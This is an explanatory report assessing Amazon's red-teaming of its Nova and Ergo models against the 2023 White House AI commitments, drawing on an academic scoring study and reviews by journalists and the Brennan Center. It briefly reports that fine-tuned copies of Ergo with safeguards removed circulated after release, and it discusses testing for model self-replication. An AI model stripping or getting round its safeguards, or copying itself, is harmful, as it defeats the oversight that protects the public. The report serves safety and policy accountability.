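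Amazon's verdicts on the Nova models can't replace a test of Ergo, because Ergo is a different model and the Nova verdicts depend on protections that Amazon gives up in an open release. In both Nova papers, the researchers called the model safe to release "under the current mitigation stack", a combination of trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. AWS runs Nova 2.0 Lite as a managed service, so it can screen prompts and responses. Someone who downloads Ergo runs it on other hardware, where Amazon's filters do not operate and Amazon cannot see the prompts, block a user or recall a copy. If Nemesys had found its radiological uplift in Ergo, the remedy Amazon chose for Nova 2.0 Lite would not have worked on the downloaded copies.

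Training builds refusals into the weights, so they are included in the download, but further training can remove them. The license forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards, yet KIberblick reported the day after release that altered versions without them were already circulating on Hugging Face. Amazon had warned in its framework that access to weights "could enable a malicious actor to remove or bypass existing guardrails".

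The test that matters for an open model is therefore the maximal capability evaluation, with every safeguard off and some allowance for what further training could add. If Ergo stays below all three thresholds under those conditions, releasing its weights is consistent with the framework. Its hardware requirements offer a little protection for now. Even the smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four of the newest data-center chips, so it won't run on a home computer, but anyone able to rent a server could use it.

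## How independent researchers judged Amazon's delivery

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed outside assessment of Amazon's red-teaming, as part of a study that scored all 16 companies that had joined the White House commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the passage describes. The researchers excluded press reports, leaks, other people's analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. They read each company's main documents, then ran a standard query for every indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the links it returned.

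Two of the four researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. Their scores matched on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this agreement is moderate. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

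### Amazon's three red-teaming scores

Amazon earned a point on one of the three red-teaming indicators. The table shows the results for the seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023.

| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | Coverage of the listed risks | Share of all 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.0% |
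| Google | Yes | Yes | No | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | 73.3% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 66.7% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Inflection | No | No | No | 36.7% |

Of the 16 companies, seven earned the point for internal red-teaming, eight for external red-teaming and only two for coverage. Amazon earned one of the three points (33%), close to the average of 35%.

To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its testing covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. For Amazon, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 AWS progress update, which they say describes manual red-teaming by staff on systems "including Amazon Titan". Their summary doesn't mention which risks the staff tested for, yet they denied Adobe and Apple the same point because those companies' risk areas were unclear. Amazon probably deserves the point anyway, because its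 Nova report describes red-teaming by its own staff, including for cybersecurity.

The zero for external red-teaming looks like a mistake. Wang and colleagues gave the reason as "No relevant evidence found", but the Nova report, which Amazon published in December 2024, names four outside organisations and describes what each tested. Wang and colleagues had read that report. Elsewhere in the same table, they write that Amazon reports "human, automated, internal, and external red teaming mechanisms but not the results". They also gave Amazon a point for reporting on societal risks, citing tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, the subjects Amazon had hired an outside firm, ActiveFence, to test.

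To earn the point for external red-teaming, a company had to describe "the role and activities of the external red team" separately from its internal work. The Nova report meets this requirement at least as well as the evidence the researchers accepted from some other companies. Cohere, for example, earned the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a shared event that Anthropic and Google also joined. Amazon's zero is most likely an oversight, because none of its three red-teaming entries cites the Nova report, while four of the entries on public reporting do. If Amazon had received the point, it would have two of the three red-teaming points, the same as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

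Amazon's other zero, for coverage, is justified. Wang and colleagues required evidence on every risk in the White House list. They found no evidence that Amazon had tested whether its models could copy themselves, or what happens when they interact with other systems and use tools. The Nova report describes no test of self-copying, so Amazon would not have earned this point even if the researchers had used that report throughout. Google did not earn it either, because its Gemini report did not cover system interaction and tool use.

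The comparison with Anthropic is less reliable. When the researchers gave Anthropic the coverage point, they mentioned red-teaming on national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, but not self-copying or tool use. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with evaluating whether its models could replicate autonomously, so there was evidence for at least one of the two. Still, they seem to have applied the test more strictly to Amazon and Google.

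### The overall score

Wang and colleagues first posted the study in August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. In the revised version, Amazon scores 20 of 30 points (66.7%), tied with Meta for fifth place. This is above the 53.3% average for all 16 companies and below the 69.0% average for the seven that signed first. Amazon's score is the same in the version published in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. The abstract of that version gives the overall average as 54%, but the results section gives it as 53.3%.

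Few of those 20 points have anything to do with testing. Amazon earned two of them by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which AI developers share information about risks. Membership was worth as many points as external red-teaming and full coverage of the risks combined. Amazon earned a third point for joining a government-run consortium on AI safety, as did all 16 companies, and a fourth for watermarking audio, because Nova did not produce any.

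The total also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and red-teaming three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much. Weighting all eight commitments equally lowers Amazon's score to 61% and the average to 49%. Correcting the error on external red-teaming would raise Amazon to 21 points, or 70%, still behind Microsoft.

The paper has other errors. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and Palantir's score on that commitment as 0% in the text and 100% in the table. These errors don't affect Amazon's red-teaming scores, but they are a reason to check individual entries against the documents they cite before relying on them.

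### What a point or a zero means

A point shows that a company published an adequate description of an activity, not that it did the activity well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring is "potentially reductive". Where the White House wording was vague, they awarded points for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. A company could get the same point whether it asked a model 30 questions about biology or 3,000, and it could keep the point even if it found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

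One indicator, from the commitment on public reporting, relates a little more directly to the red-teaming itself. It gives a point to companies that published the results of the adversarial testing they used to decide whether a model was fit for release. Amazon and Google scored zero because they had described their methods without giving results, while Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI earned the point. Amazon's zero is fair, since the Nova report gives no success rates for the attacks.

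A company can score zero because it did nothing, because it did something but didn't disclose it, or because the scorers missed the evidence, as they did with Amazon's external testing. A zero also doesn't show that the company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model (Nova, for Amazon) without asking whether the scope clause covered that model.

The researchers accept that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and that security or confidentiality may sometimes prevent it. They still consider it fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made prominent public promises and say they favor transparency. They also argue that using only a company's own documents lets each company control its score, and that companies could probably disclose more without harming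 their finances, reputation or security.

This reply is stronger for red-teaming procedures than Wang and colleagues suggest, because Amazon promised in the first commitment to disclose them. It is weaker for results, because of the exception for dangerous capabilities. That exception could cover details of how Nova answered questions about biological weapons, but it is a poor reason for withholding how often ActiveFence got the model to produce hate speech.

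Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a report, for instance after six months, on what each company did to meet each promise. They cite a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it did under each, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic met them. They also want such reports to show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. Their scores can't show this, since Amazon might have red-teamed Titan and Nova without any promise to the White House. A company selling models to businesses has its own reasons to look for embarrassing failures.

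### Reviews by journalists and the Brennan Center

Two news outlets reviewed the commitments around their first anniversary in July 2024, when Titan was still Amazon's main family of models. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. He noted that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

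Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even when companies claim to have red-teamed comprehensively, outsiders don't know the results or "exactly what they are testing for". He was criticizing the industry in general, but his criticism also applies to what Amazon had published about Titan.

The article contains no finding on Amazon's testing. It mentions Amazon only through a remark by Shannon Kellogg, one of the company's vice presidents for public policy, that the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments. The remark concerns the commitments' political usefulness and is not evidence of whether Amazon kept them.

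The other review was by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, who asked the seven original signatories what they had done and got answers from all but Inflection. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on public reporting and information sharing. They describe their own results as largely in agreement with hers. Their summary covers the companies as a group, not Amazon specifically. Because the review relied on short answers that companies gave to a journalist, it is weaker evidence about any one company's tests than the documents those companies published.

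In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked Amazon directly about the White House commitments and an accord on AI and elections that companies had signed at a security conference in Munich that February, according to correspondence the Center released (Brennan Center, 2025). The Center announced that it would publish an analysis of progress on both agreements in February 2025.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates companies only on the Munich accord. One of the accord's eight pledges is to assess models for election-related risks, which overlaps with red-teaming for political misinformation, but the accord does not cover biological weapons or hacking. A rating under it therefore does not establish whether Amazon kept its 2023 commitment.

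The method would limit what such a rating could show, even about elections. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted the companies' written claims as true without checking them against outside information. Its best rating was "commitment met per self-report". Its lowest rating covered both companies that had not met a pledge and those that had provided no information, so it is ambiguous in the same way as a zero from Wang and colleagues. Only 12 of the 27 signatories answered the Center's request. The Center concluded that independent observers often cannot verify the progress companies report, and proposed that signatories to future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits.

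### Models released after 2024

Outside researchers have scored Amazon against the 2023 commitment only on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The first Nova report was published about four weeks before Wang and colleagues' cutoff, early enough to be included. The Frontier Model Safety Framework and everything Amazon has published about Nova Premier, Nova 2.0 Lite and Ergo came too late. METR reviewed two of those models, but its reviews covered only automated AI research and did not assess the White House commitment.

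Amazon's later documents would probably change at least one score on the same indicators. Amazon has published some results of expert testing, such as Nemesys's biology figures for Nova Premier. That ought to earn the point for reporting adversarial testing. However, those figures came out after launch, and the indicator concerns tests used to judge whether a model is fit for release.

Amazon would find the coverage point harder to earn. It has since run simulations in which copies of Nova Premier used software tools, which addresses one of the two gaps that Wang and colleagues identified. The other gap is self-copying, a risk that the White House text names. None of the three critical capability thresholds in Amazon's framework is specifically about self-copying, so a developer can follow the framework in full and still leave it out.
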